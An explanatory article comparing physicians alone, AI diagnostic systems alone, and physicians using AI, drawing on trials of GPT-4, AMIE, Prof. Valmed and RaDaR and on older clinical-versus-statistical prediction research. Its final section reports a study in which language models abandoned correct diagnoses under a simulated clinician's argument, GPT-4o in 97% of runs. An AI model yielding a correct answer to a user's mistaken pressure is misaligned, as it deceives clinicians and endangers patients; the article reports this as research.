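# Physician-AI teams performing worse than the AI alone

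## How a doctor, a machine and a doctor using the machine are compared

A physician-AI team is a doctor who sees the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system and then makes the decision. In several controlled studies, such teams diagnosed no better than doctors working without the system, or did better than those doctors but worse than the system alone. This is puzzling because the doctors could see the system's answer, or get it by asking, and would have matched the system if they had copied its answer every time.

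### Three conditions, two kinds of success

A full comparison scores three conditions on the same cases. The *unaided doctor* decides without the AI's output, though often with ordinary references such as the online manual UpToDate or a search engine. The *machine alone* is the AI's answer, unchanged by a clinician. The *team* is a clinician who sees the AI's output and makes the final decision.

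*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields and distinguished two ways for a team to succeed. *Augmentation* means the team does better than the unaided human. *Synergy* means it does better than both the unaided human and the machine alone. Suppose that on 100 cases the unaided doctors get 70 right, the machine alone 90 and the team 78. The team achieves augmentation, because it gets eight more cases right than the unaided doctors, but not synergy, because it gets twelve fewer right than the machine alone. On average, the pooled experiments also showed augmentation without synergy.

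The comparison that matters depends on the decision being made. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, a doctor will make the decision either way, so a hospital needs to know whether doctors do better with the machine than without it (augmentation). But Vaccaro and colleagues point out that most people who talk about the potential of combining humans and AI implicitly assume synergy, where the combination does better than either alone, because otherwise they would just use the better of the two. A trial that doesn't measure how the machine performs alone cannot test for synergy.

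The first randomised trial of GPT-4 as a diagnostic aid included all three conditions. GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that answers questions in prose. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose cases using either ordinary references or ordinary references plus GPT-4. They then ran GPT-4 alone three times on the same cases. Physicians graded all the answers without knowing which group each came from. GPT-4 alone outscored both groups of doctors, but this comparison was secondary and exploratory, and only the doctors were randomised.

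### What a score measures

Accuracy, the share of cases a reader gets right, is the simplest measure, but it is misleading when disease is rare. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) included 129,807 screening mammograms that American radiologists had read without computer help. Of these, 639 were followed by a cancer diagnosis within the follow-up period of up to a year. The radiologists had flagged 558 of the 639 and correctly cleared 118,025 of the other 129,168. They were right about 91% of the time, whereas calling every mammogram normal would have been right 99.5% of the time.

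For this reason, researchers measure accuracy with two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease whom the reader flags, here 558 of 639, or 87%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the disease whom the reader clears, here 91%. A radiologist who calls women back on weaker suspicion finds more cancers but also alarms more healthy women, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. It can therefore be hard to tell whether two radiologists differ in skill or only in caution.

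The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve avoids this problem. The reader gives each case a degree of suspicion, such as a probability, instead of a yes or no. The researcher then plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible cut-off. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease received a higher suspicion than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. The area doesn't measure whether anyone picked a sensible cut-off, so a machine with the larger area can still make worse decisions.

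None of these measures suits an open question such as "what is wrong with this patient, and what would you do next?" To score answers to such questions, Goh and colleagues adapted structured reflection, a grid from medical education. The doctor writes down three candidate diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Each plausible candidate earns a point. The supporting findings, the opposing findings, the final diagnosis and the next steps each earn up to two points for correctness. The score is the percentage of available points, so a score of 80% does not mean that 80% of diagnoses were right. A doctor who recognises the disease at once but writes down few findings will score lower than one who writes everything out.

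### Where the cases and the right answers come from

Most of the language-model trials use *vignettes*, which are written patient cases. Goh's team took theirs from a set of 105 that an earlier study of diagnostic software had built from real patients. The cases included the history, physical examination and laboratory results available at the first evaluation. They had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. Four physicians picked six, avoiding both simple cases and exceedingly rare diseases. They also reworded phrases that would have given the diagnosis away. For example, they replaced "livedo reticularis", a skin sign that points to a short list of diseases, with a description of a purple, red, lacy rash.

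With a vignette, researchers can give dozens of doctors and a machine exactly the same problem, which they cannot do on a ward. But somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and decided what was worth writing down, so a vignette does not test a doctor's skill in doing those things.

The *diagnostic standard* is the answer against which a study scores everyone. Mammography has an unusually good one, because researchers can link each image to a cancer registry and see who received a diagnosis. Many other questions, such as how likely a faint shadow on a chest X-ray is to be pneumonia or which test a doctor should order next, have no later fact to check. For these, the standard is usually the pooled judgement of experts. In the GPT-4 trial, two physicians graded each case independently and met to settle any difference of more than 10% of the score. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa)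 was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is respectable for this kind of work but leaves a fair amount of noise. Expert panels can also be wrong, and a doctor or machine that gives the right answer in those cases loses marks for it.

The standard used to score predictions can itself favour the doctors. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, re-examined a 1941 study of electroshock therapy in which psychiatric staff predicted at a conference how each patient would respond, and a staff meeting after the treatment judged how each had responded. They infer that the predictions probably influenced the judgements and made the psychiatrists look more accurate. Even so, a 30-item scale did better. Among patients who went into remission, it had correctly predicted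 the outcome for 90%, compared with 52% for the psychiatrists. Hiding from the graders who produced each answer, as Goh's team did, guards against this bias.

### Why researchers expected the team to win

Part of the case for teams is a theorem that a coherent decision maker always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the theorem to a 1967 proof by the statistician I. J. Good, with forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

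The proof is short. Suppose the evidence can turn out in several ways, *e*, each with probability P(*e*), and the decision maker can choose among several actions, *a*, each with some expected value. Someone who ignores the evidence has to pick one action for all outcomes. Someone who looks can pick the best action for each:

Σ P(*e*) × [best *a* given *e*] ≥ best single *a* of Σ P(*e*) × [value of *a* given *e*]

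The left side can never be smaller, because picking the same action every time is still an option. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the result to uncertain evidence, which is the usual kind in medicine.

A doctor who makes the best use of a machine's answers must do at least as well as either alone, because the doctor could always ignore the machine or always copy it. Often the doctor will do better than both. In a simple example, a doctor chooses between two diagnoses with help from a machine that is right 80% of the time whichever is true, and whose errors are unrelated to the doctor's. The doctor is 60% sure of the answer in half the cases and 90% sure in the other half, and these confidences are accurate, so the doctor alone is right 75% of the time. When the machine disagrees in an unsure case, the probability of its diagnosis rises from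 40% to 73%, and the doctor should switch. In a sure case it rises only from 10% to 31%, and the doctor should not switch. A doctor who follows this rule matches the machine's 80% in the unsure cases and gets 90% of the sure ones right by overruling the machine when they disagree. The doctor using the machine is therefore right in 85% of cases overall, compared with 75% for the doctor alone and 80% for the machine alone.

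The guarantee holds only if using the advice takes no time and has no other drawback, and the person receiving it weighs it correctly. A doctor who gives the advice too much or too little weight can score lower than the machine, or even lower than they would unaided.

Doctors also know things the machine is not given. They can see that the patient is grey and sweating, or remember how the same patient looked months earlier. This is a good reason to expect synergy on a ward, but a weaker one in a vignette study, where doctor and machine read the same text. Psychologists spent decades testing whether such extra information lets human judges beat a formula.

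### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a review of studies comparing clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the evidence, with statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines it. In one of them, by Sarbin in 1943, counsellors and a formula predicted the grades of college freshmen. The formula used two numbers, an aptitude score and the high-school record. The counsellors had both, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. The counsellors predicted about as well as the formula for women and significantly worse for men.

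Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's count of 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly he admitted them. In all but one, the formula roughly equalled or beat the clinician. Four decades later Grove and Meehl withdrew the exception, because its statistics were inflated and the result was really a tie. By then Grove had collected 136 studies of health and human behaviour, including medical diagnosis. The formula was clearly ahead in 64, the two were about level in 64, and the clinician was ahead in 8. "Clearly ahead" meant a gap at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The published version, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues, puts the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10%.

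In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information used in the formula and more, and in none did the formula have more information than the clinicians. Yet only eight studies favoured the clinicians. Extra information evidently does not help much if clinicians combine it badly. The eight studies had nothing obvious in common, so they do not reveal a type of case in which clinicians reliably do better.

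Clinicians replied that they used both methods. Grove and Meehl rejected this reply. If the equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant. This is a fair point, but it leaves open what happens when the committee sees the equation's prediction before it votes. Studies in the tally had to include a human prediction and a mechanical one, but the human did not have to see the mechanical one first. The evidence from this period is therefore strong on how unaided clinicians compare with formulas, but much thinner on how clinicians perform when they use one.

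### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Breast screening was the first area of medicine to use physician-machine teams on a large scale. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether each mark deserves a further look. The US Food and Drug Administration approved CAD in 1998. In 2001, radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

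The large studies of ordinary practice came after much of this growth. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which adopted CAD during the study. *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), from the US National Institutes of Health, reported that radiologists using the software recalled 32% more women for further tests and 20% more women had a biopsy, with no clear effect on early detection. Fenton's team estimated that each additional cancer diagnosis due to CAD came with 156 needless recalls and 14 needless biopsies.

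The software did better the following year in a randomised trial in England. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) covered 31,057 women and compared one reader using CAD with double reading, which is more sensitive than single reading. According to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading*, performance was comparable. This is evidence that CAD can replace a second radiologist, but not that it helps a radiologist who would otherwise read alone, as in Fenton's facilities.

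Lehman and colleagues examined again whether computer-aided detection (CAD) helps radiologists read mammograms, this time with digital images and radiologists who'd had years to get used to the software. They compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and the cancer detection rate was 4.1 per 1,000 women in both groups. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results. Among 107 radiologists who had worked both ways, sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without, but the researchers advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup analysis. The mammograms were also not assigned at random, and radiologists may have used CAD for harder cases. Even so, the absence of any benefit in a sample this large is hard to dismiss.

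CAD is an imperfect precedent for the newer studies because the software read mammograms poorly. On the most optimistic estimate, it would help radiologists find one extra cancer per 1,000 women while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks, or two to four per woman. A clinic that acted on all of them would have recalled nearly everyone. Radiologists had to dismiss almost everything the software marked and, unsurprisingly, gained little from it. The systems in the recent trials, however, outperformed the doctors when working alone, and dismissing these systems' output is usually a mistake.

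## Doctors using GPT-4 against GPT-4 alone

Trials of language models as diagnostic aids have produced three results that are easy to confuse. In one trial, doctors using the model did no better than unaided doctors, which gives a hospital reason to doubt that the software is worth buying. In another, doctors using the model did better than unaided doctors but worse than the model alone. In a third, they did better than unaided doctors and about as well as the model alone.

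### No gain over the unaided doctor

Goh and colleagues ran their first GPT-4 trial in the last weeks of 2023. They recruited the 50 physicians through Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the University of Virginia. About half were residents (doctors still in specialist training), and 44 worked in internal medicine. Fourteen had used the chatbot once or never, and another 15 used it less than once a month.

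The researchers gave each doctor an hour to work through up to six vignettes and told them to put good answers ahead of finishing. They barred the control group from using language models. The GPT-4 group received no instructions on how to use the chatbot or how often. All 22 doctors whose chat logs survived used it.

The doctors completed 244 cases, 125 with GPT-4 and 119 without. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. After allowing for differences between doctors and between cases, the researchers estimated a gain of 2 percentage points from using GPT-4. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, was −4 to 8 points, so GPT-4 may have made the doctors slightly worse or helped them by several points. The researchers had chosen the number of participants to detect a difference of 8 points, so they could easily have missed a benefit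 of 4 or 5. They also found no clear difference in speed. The median time per case was 519 seconds with GPT-4 and 565 without, but times varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

GPT-4 may have helped doctors with their final diagnoses. The odds that a final diagnosis was at least partly correct were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4 as without it (confidence interval 0.9 to 4.0). The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the data do not establish an improvement, but the best estimate is more encouraging than the 2-point gain in the overall score.

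The two measures can diverge because the final diagnosis earns few of the marks. The structured-reflection grid gives up to 15 marks for the three candidate diagnoses and the findings for and against them, two for the final diagnosis, and two for the next steps. A final diagnosis that is merely plausible or not specific enough earns one mark. The published scores fit this total of 19 marks per case, since 74%, for example, is 14 out of 19. On that total, the candidates and findings account for nearly four-fifths of the marks, and the final diagnosis for only about a tenth. The gain of 2 percentage points is less than half a mark per case.

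To test GPT-4 alone, the researchers wrote and refined a prompt, pasted it into the chatbot with each vignette and its questions, and gave the graders its unedited answers. The median score over three runs of the six cases was 92%, or about 17.5 points out of 19. Given how the marks were divided, some of GPT-4's lead may come from thoroughness, because a language model can fill in the whole grid in seconds, while a doctor with six cases and an hour has ten minutes for each.

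After statistical adjustment, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the control group of doctors working without it, with a confidence interval of 2 to 30. Goh's team concluded that GPT-4 also outperformed the doctors who used it, but they reported this test only for the control group. The doctors who used GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than the control group, which puts GPT-4 roughly 14 points ahead of them. A confidence interval as wide as the published one would run from 0 to 28, so the lead is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

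The interval is wide because there were only six cases. GPT-4 gave eighteen answers, three per case, but runs of the same prompt on the same case tend to resemble each other, and the researchers' statistical model treated them as repeat attempts by one participant. Six other cases might have produced a noticeably larger or smaller lead. Goh's team warned that this exploratory comparison does not justify letting GPT-4 diagnose patients without a doctor.

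### A gain that falls short of the machine

Google researchers found a clearer benefit to doctors from using AI, and a clearer shortfall compared with the AI alone, with a model called the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE). They built it on PaLM 2, a general language model, and trained it further on medical questions, conversations between doctors and patients, and summaries of health records. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE on 302 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The reports come from conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital at which an expert tries to work out a difficult diagnosis from the patient's history and early test results. These cases are far harder than the ones doctors see on an ordinary day.

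The task was to write a *differential diagnosis*, a list of the diseases that could explain the patient's condition. Twenty American internists with a median of nine years' experience took part. Two internists with similar experience read each case, and each first wrote a list of three to ten diseases without help. One then revised their list using search engines and reference works, while the other used AMIE and was also allowed to search. A specialist who had seen the full case report judged the lists without knowing who or what had produced them.

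The main measure was top-10 accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis appeared among the first ten on the list. The doctors' lists included it in 33.6% of cases before any help, 44.4% after using search, and 51.7% after using AMIE. AMIE alone reached 59.1%. The doctors using AMIE achieved augmentation but not synergy, since they scored about 7 percentage points above the doctors using search and about 7 below AMIE alone.

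The comparison with search probably understates how much AMIE helped, because the doctors in the AMIE condition started with worse lists. On a related quality rating, 29% of their unaided lists included the correct diagnosis, compared with 37% in the search condition. The doctors using AMIE also improved more from first list to second. They added the correct diagnosis to 73 lists that had lacked it and dropped it from 11 that had included it, while those using search added it to 37 and dropped it from 12.

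By these counts, most of the shortfall came from correct diagnoses that AMIE could produce but that never reached the doctors' lists. If the doctors had kept the right diagnosis in all 11 of the lists from which they dropped it, their accuracy would have risen only to about 55%, still below AMIE's 59%. The doctors didn't need much skill to get an answer from AMIE, because the interface already contained the text of the case and the researchers supplied an opening question that asked for the ten most likely diagnoses.

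AMIE improved doctors' top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first diagnosis on the list, barely more than search did. Doctors scored 15.9% unaided, 24.3% after using search and 25.2% after using AMIE, while AMIE alone scored 29.2%. Compared with search, AMIE helped them think of more possibilities but barely helped them decide which was most likely. Thinking of more possibilities is still useful, because a doctor who has never thought of a disease will not test for it. But a headline figure based on the top ten diagnoses makes AMIE look more helpful than it is to a doctor who has to pick one disease to treat.

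AMIE's longer lists do not explain its higher accuracy. A longer list is more likely to include the right answer, and AMIE always gave ten diagnoses, while the doctors using it gave a median of eight. But when the researchers cut AMIE's lists to the number of diagnoses the doctors had given, its accuracy was 59.4%, practically unchanged. The doctors scored lower even though they saw the images and tables in the case reports and AMIE received only the text. Many of the clinicians in Meehl's tally also had extra information and scored lower.

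Memorization is harder to rule out, because the journal published the cases between 2013 and 2023 and some of the text may have been in the data Google used to train PaLM 2. In the 56 cases where McDuff and colleagues found no overlap with that data, AMIE scored 55.4% and the doctors using it scored 52.3%, a gap of about 3 points. In cases with partial overlap, the scores were 61.4% and 51.4%, a gap of 10 points. Three points in 56 cases is about two cases, so the difference between the two gaps may be due to chance, but AMIE's lead could be smaller on cases that are new to it.

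The Google team did compare AMIE directly with the doctors using it on another measure, specialists' ratings of how appropriate each list was on a scale from 1 to 5. AMIE's lists averaged 4.34, those of doctors using AMIE 4.06, and those of doctors using search 3.80. The difference between AMIE and the doctors using it was statistically significant. This is better evidence of a team doing worse than the AI alone than the GPT-4 trial provides, because the Google team tested the difference directly and used 302 cases, while the GPT-4 trial used six vignettes.

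### Parity with the machine

The group behind the first GPT-4 trial soon ran another, with a different kind of question and a better result for the doctors. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested *management reasoning*, which means deciding what to do about a patient: which tests to order, whether to treat, and how to fit the plan to the person. Often there is no single right answer. Suppose doctors happen to find a two-centimetre nodule in the upper part of a hospital patient's lung. There is a high chance that it is cancer, but what to do next depends on the patient:

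- An immediate biopsy may be best for someone who is unlikely to come back.
- A later outpatient biopsy may suit a patient whose health system can guarantee follow-up.
- A PET scan may suit someone reluctant to have an invasive procedure.
- Periodic imaging may be enough for someone with a short life expectancy.

For each of five cases, a panel of two generalists, two specialists and a member of the research team agreed on a marking scheme that gave points for every answer they thought reasonable. The case of a 72-year-old who developed an irregular heartbeat after gallbladder surgery carried 23 points for the initial tests, the decision about blood thinners and the plan for monitoring after discharge. A strong sample answer earned 21 points and a weak one 8. The schemes were so comprehensive that a score of 40% could not be read as a pass or a fail.

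The researchers recruited 92 physicians through the same three institutions and gave each an hour. The doctors received each case in stages and could not change earlier answers after seeing new information. As before, half could use GPT-4 along with their usual references, and the other half had only the references. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone five times on each case, which gave 25 answers.

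Doctors using GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for doctors without it. The adjusted difference was 6.5 points, with a confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.2, so this time the benefit was clear. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, less than a point above the doctors using it.

The confidence interval for the difference between doctors using GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone ran from 9 points in GPT-4's favour to 7 in the doctors' favour, so the study did not show that the two were equally good. A difference at either end would be larger than the doctors' entire gain from using GPT-4. With only 25 answers from GPT-4 alone, the researchers also could not establish that it beat the unaided doctors. Its estimated lead over them was 7.3 points, slightly more than the lead of the doctors using GPT-4, but the interval ran from −0.7 to 15.4. Doctors could also match GPT-4's average score in different ways.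 They could copy it every time, or they could improve some of its answers and worsen others to the same extent.

Doctors using GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, 802 seconds compared with 690. Longer work and longer answers both tended to earn more marks, and the graders did not deduct marks for wrong answers, so a doctor could benefit from writing more. When the researchers adjusted for time, the gain from using GPT-4 fell from 6.5 points to 5.4. When they adjusted for the length of the answers, it fell to 3.7, with an interval of 0.7 to 6.7. Some of the gain may therefore have come from longer answers. But adjusting for length may also remove a real benefit, because a doctor whom GPT-4 reminds of a necessary test will write a longer answer to include it.

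Because the marking scheme ignored wrong answers, one of the researchers separately rated every response for possible harm, without knowing which group it came from. The likelihood of harm was high in 4.2% of responses from doctors using GPT-4 and 2.9% of those from doctors without it, and medium in 8.5% and 11.4%, respectively. The potential harm was severe in 7.7% and 7.5%. GPT-4 does not seem to have made the doctors' plans more dangerous, though a single reviewer's ratings are weak evidence.

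The second trial included some diagnostic questions, and on these the doctors using GPT-4 gained 12.1 points (interval 3.1 to 21.0), more than they gained on the management questions. This contradicts the inference that GPT-4 helps doctors with treatment but not with diagnosis. The main results of the two trials are also closer than "no benefit" and "benefit" suggest. The first is compatible with a gain of up to 8 points and the second with a gain of as little as 2.7. Points on the two marking schemes are not equivalent, but the overlap is large enough that part of the contrast may be chance.

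### Rheumatology and rare diseases in 2026

A rheumatology trial published in 2026 appears to repeat the first GPT-4 result, but the explanation is different. Johannes Knitza of Philipps-Universität Marburg and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. The 82 physicians in the trial came from seven institutions in Germany and Norway, and about a quarter were rheumatologists. The control group could use anything except language models, according to the trial's registry entry, reproduced in Veeva's *evaluation of a retrieval augmented large language model as a diagnostic copilot*.

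The doctors diagnosed three cases from published reports, first unaided and then with either Prof. Valmed or ordinary resources. The diseases were Cogan syndrome, dermatomyositis and familial Mediterranean fever. In the Cogan case, a 61-year-old man had ringing in the ears, worsening hearing, joint pain, blurred vision and red eyes. The main measure was accuracy, meaning how often the diagnosis a doctor considered most likely was correct. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with Prof. Valmed and from 23.3% to 35.0% with ordinary resources. Both groups improved by about half, so Prof. Valmed did not improve accuracy more than ordinary resources did.

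Doctors using GPT-4 took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the control group. If the accuracy really is the same, a busy clinic might find the time saved worthwhile.

Knitza's team also tested the model alone. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reported that it ranked the right diagnosis first 33.3% of the time, the same as the doctors using it and slightly less than the doctors without it. The model had no advantage over the doctors on these cases, although Yesil Science presents the trial as an example of a capable model whose users don't benefit from its ability. In the first GPT-4 trial, by contrast, the model alone scored far higher than the doctors, but access to it barely improved their scores.

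The results change slightly when a doctor gets credit for having the right diagnosis among three candidates. Doctors using Prof. Valmed scored 49.2%, the machine alone 47.6% and the control group 39.2%. As with AMIE, the machine may have been better at broadening the list than at choosing from it. But the difference between the two groups of doctors was not statistically significant, and three cases are too few to draw a firm conclusion. A machine can score exactly one-third, for example, by getting the same case right every time and the other two wrong.

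Prof. Valmed did increase the doctors' confidence. Before they used it, the doctors in that group had an average confidence of 39% in their diagnoses, and 22% of the diagnoses were right. Afterwards, their average confidence was 57% and their accuracy 33%, so confidence had risen by 18 points and accuracy by 11. The control group showed the same pattern. MedPage Today also reported that, in exploratory analyses, the researchers found substantial over-reliance on the machine and little sign of under-reliance.

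The largest improvement was in diagnosing rare diseases. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, developed RaDaR, an open-source model trained on about 154,000 case descriptions, two-thirds of them synthetic. They randomly assigned 84 Chinese physicians from 28 hospitals to use either the internet alone or the internet and RaDaR. Each doctor diagnosed five cases in their own specialty, taken from records at Peking Union Medical College Hospital. The researchers had cut off each record before the diagnosis or any definitive test appeared.

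Without help, the two groups diagnosed 11.5% and 13.3% of cases correctly. The control group reached 28.0% using the internet, and the other group reached 49.4% using both the internet and RaDaR. The difference was 21 points, with a confidence interval of 11 to 32. Both groups spent just under four minutes per case. The researchers excluded eight doctors who did not finish, but this cannot explain the result, because the RaDaR group would still have averaged about 40% if all eight had been in it and scored zero.

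Chen and colleagues did not report RaDaR's score on the cases the doctors diagnosed. The trial is therefore strong evidence of augmentation, but it cannot test for synergy or show whether the doctors did worse than RaDaR alone. The nearest figure comes from a separate evaluation on 211 patient records from the same hospital, where RaDaR's first five suggestions included the right disease 66.9% of the time. That is well above the doctors' 49.4%, but the scoring differed. Counting five suggestions gave RaDaR more chances to be right, while the graders in the physician trial were more lenient and accepted closely related diagnoses. The records also differed, so it remains unclear whether the doctors did worse than RaDaR, and if so, by how much.

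RaDaR's users made fewer errors than doctors using the internet alone, but they were more confident when they were wrong. They reported high or very high confidence in 65.9% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 27.1% for the internet-only group. A doctor who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis is less likely to keep looking for the right one.

One rheumatology trial did find synergy, in participants with less training than any of these doctors. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), students using a language model were more accurate than both students using conventional resources and the model alone. They also took longer, averaging 505 seconds per case compared with 287 for the control group, whereas Prof. Valmed's users cut their time by more than half and gained no accuracy. The students may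 have spent the extra time checking the model's suggestions, but this is only a guess, because the two trials differed in participants and in much else.

### How much of the machine's lead reached the doctors

The table lists the five physician trials. The unaided group is the doctors who had ordinary references. The percentages measure different things, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

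| Trial | What the score measures | Unaided doctor | Team | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 on diagnosis | Median share of available marks | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| McDuff and colleagues, AMIE | Right diagnosis in the top ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Goh and colleagues (2025), GPT-4 on management | Average share of available marks | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| MedPage Today, Prof. Valmed | Right diagnosis ranked first | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
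| Chen and colleagues, RaDaR | Right diagnosis | 28.0% | 49.4% | Not reported |

The trials can be compared by dividing the doctors' gain from using the AI by the AI's lead over unaided doctors. In the first GPT-4 trial, using the adjusted figures, doctors gained 2 points when the AI's lead was 16, or about an eighth. They gained half of the lead with AMIE and about nine-tenths in the GPT-4 management trial. The fraction is meaningless for Prof. Valmed, which had no lead, and can't be calculated for RaDaR. These fractions are rough, because each divides one uncertain number by another. Still, they show that doctors do not lose a fixed share of the AI's lead, even with the same model, since the smallest and largest fractions both came from trials of GPT-4.

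The AI's lead over doctors has probably grown since the GPT-4 and AMIE trials, which used models from 2023. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes a system that simulates a panel of clinical experts and works through a case step by step. The system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Suppose that such a system is right 80% of the time and unaided doctors are right 40% of the time. If doctors using it closed half of that gap, as AMIE's users did, they would be right 60% of the time. They would gain 20 points, far more than AMIE's users gained over doctors using search, but would still be 20 points less accurate than the AI alone.

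## Getting a good answer out of the machine

A doctor using a chatbot can score lower than the chatbot alone for two reasons. The conversation may never produce the answer the chatbot gave when researchers tested it alone, or the doctor may see that answer and leave it out of the final decision. A hospital could address the first problem by sending the chatbot the whole patient record with a well-tested question, but this wouldn't help a doctor who sees the right diagnosis and dismisses it.

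### The prompting explanation

In the first GPT-4 trial, the model working alone received whole vignettes and a refined prompt, while the doctors wrote their own prompts without training. Goh and colleagues suggested that this difference might explain GPT-4's high score, because a language model's output depends heavily on how the user words the prompt. They proposed training doctors to write better prompts or building ready-made ones into hospital software. *From Tool to Teammate*, which reports a later trial of a customised GPT-4, cites the same explanation.

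The trial provides only weak evidence on whether skill with the chatbot matters. Doctors who already used it more than once a month scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, while less frequent users scored half a point lower. Skill could explain that pattern, but the confidence interval for the frequent users ran from −7 to 16, and frequent users are not necessarily skilled.

### What doctors typed in

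The chat logs from both GPT-4 trials provide better evidence. In *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) sorted 95 diagnostic cases and 158 management cases from these logs by how much of the vignette the doctor had entered. Doctors most often pasted in the whole vignette or typed short queries, as they would into a search engine. Some pasted selected parts or wrote a summary instead.

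Siden's team also interviewed 22 physicians who had used GPT-4 on three of the cases. One had assumed that pasting in a full case would overwhelm the chatbot. Another disliked pasting because it felt like outsourcing all the thinking. Some newcomers learned only as they used the chatbot that they could paste in long passages. One doctor who tried both pasting and summarizing found that the chatbot used details from the pasted case that the doctor's own summary had glossed over.

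Even so, doctors who pasted in the whole vignette did not score higher than the others in either trial, though Siden and colleagues had expected them to. If missing details explained most of GPT-4's lead, these doctors should have come much closer to its 92%. The result is not decisive, because the doctors chose their own methods. They may have pasted the hard cases and typed short queries when they already knew most of the answer, which would hide a benefit from pasting. But the AMIE trial also suggests that missing details were not the main problem, because its doctors scored below the machine even with the case already loaded into the chat.

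A longer input is not always better, either. In *Influence of medical educational background on the diagnostic quality of ChatGPT‐4 responses*, Gilardi, Ballabio and colleagues (2025) asked 15 medical students, residents and specialists to summarise five difficult cases for ChatGPT-4. An investigator added the same request for the five likeliest diagnoses to every summary, so only the summaries varied. The residents' summaries produced better-ranked diagnoses than the students' did (odds ratio 2.33, interval 1.27 to 4.28), but the specialists' summaries were not clearly better than the students'. The intervals are probably too narrow, because three raters scored each answer almost identically and the analysis treated the three scores as independent.

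When ChatGPT-4 ranked the right diagnosis first or second, the summary was usually short and focused. Longer, less targeted summaries of the same cases tended to produce wrong answers. Gilardi and colleagues suggest that some successful participants may already have suspected the right disease. A doctor who suspects the answer will pick out the findings that point to it, and the machine will tend to confirm the suspicion. It would be much less help to a doctor who had no idea what was wrong.

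### Questions that contain the doctor's opinion

One physician in Siden's interviews told the chatbot which diagnosis they planned to submit and asked whether the data supported it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such an opinion changes the reply, using 61 published cases and 21 configurations of eight language models. Each model first listed possible diagnoses from the case alone. It then received the case again with a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps, and was told to do its own analysis.

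When the clinician's list omitted the right diagnosis, the models included it in their own lists 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points. When the clinician's list contained the right diagnosis, the average rose by 20.4 points, partly because the models repeated the clinician's list. A doctor who has missed the right diagnosis may therefore, with no way of knowing it, get a worse answer than the model would have given alone.

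Arguing with the machine can have the same effect. GPT-4o switched away from a right diagnosis in 97% of runs when a simulated clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5, set to reason at length before answering, switched in only 6% to 7%. But when it had started with a wrong diagnosis, it accepted only about 27% of arguments for the right one.

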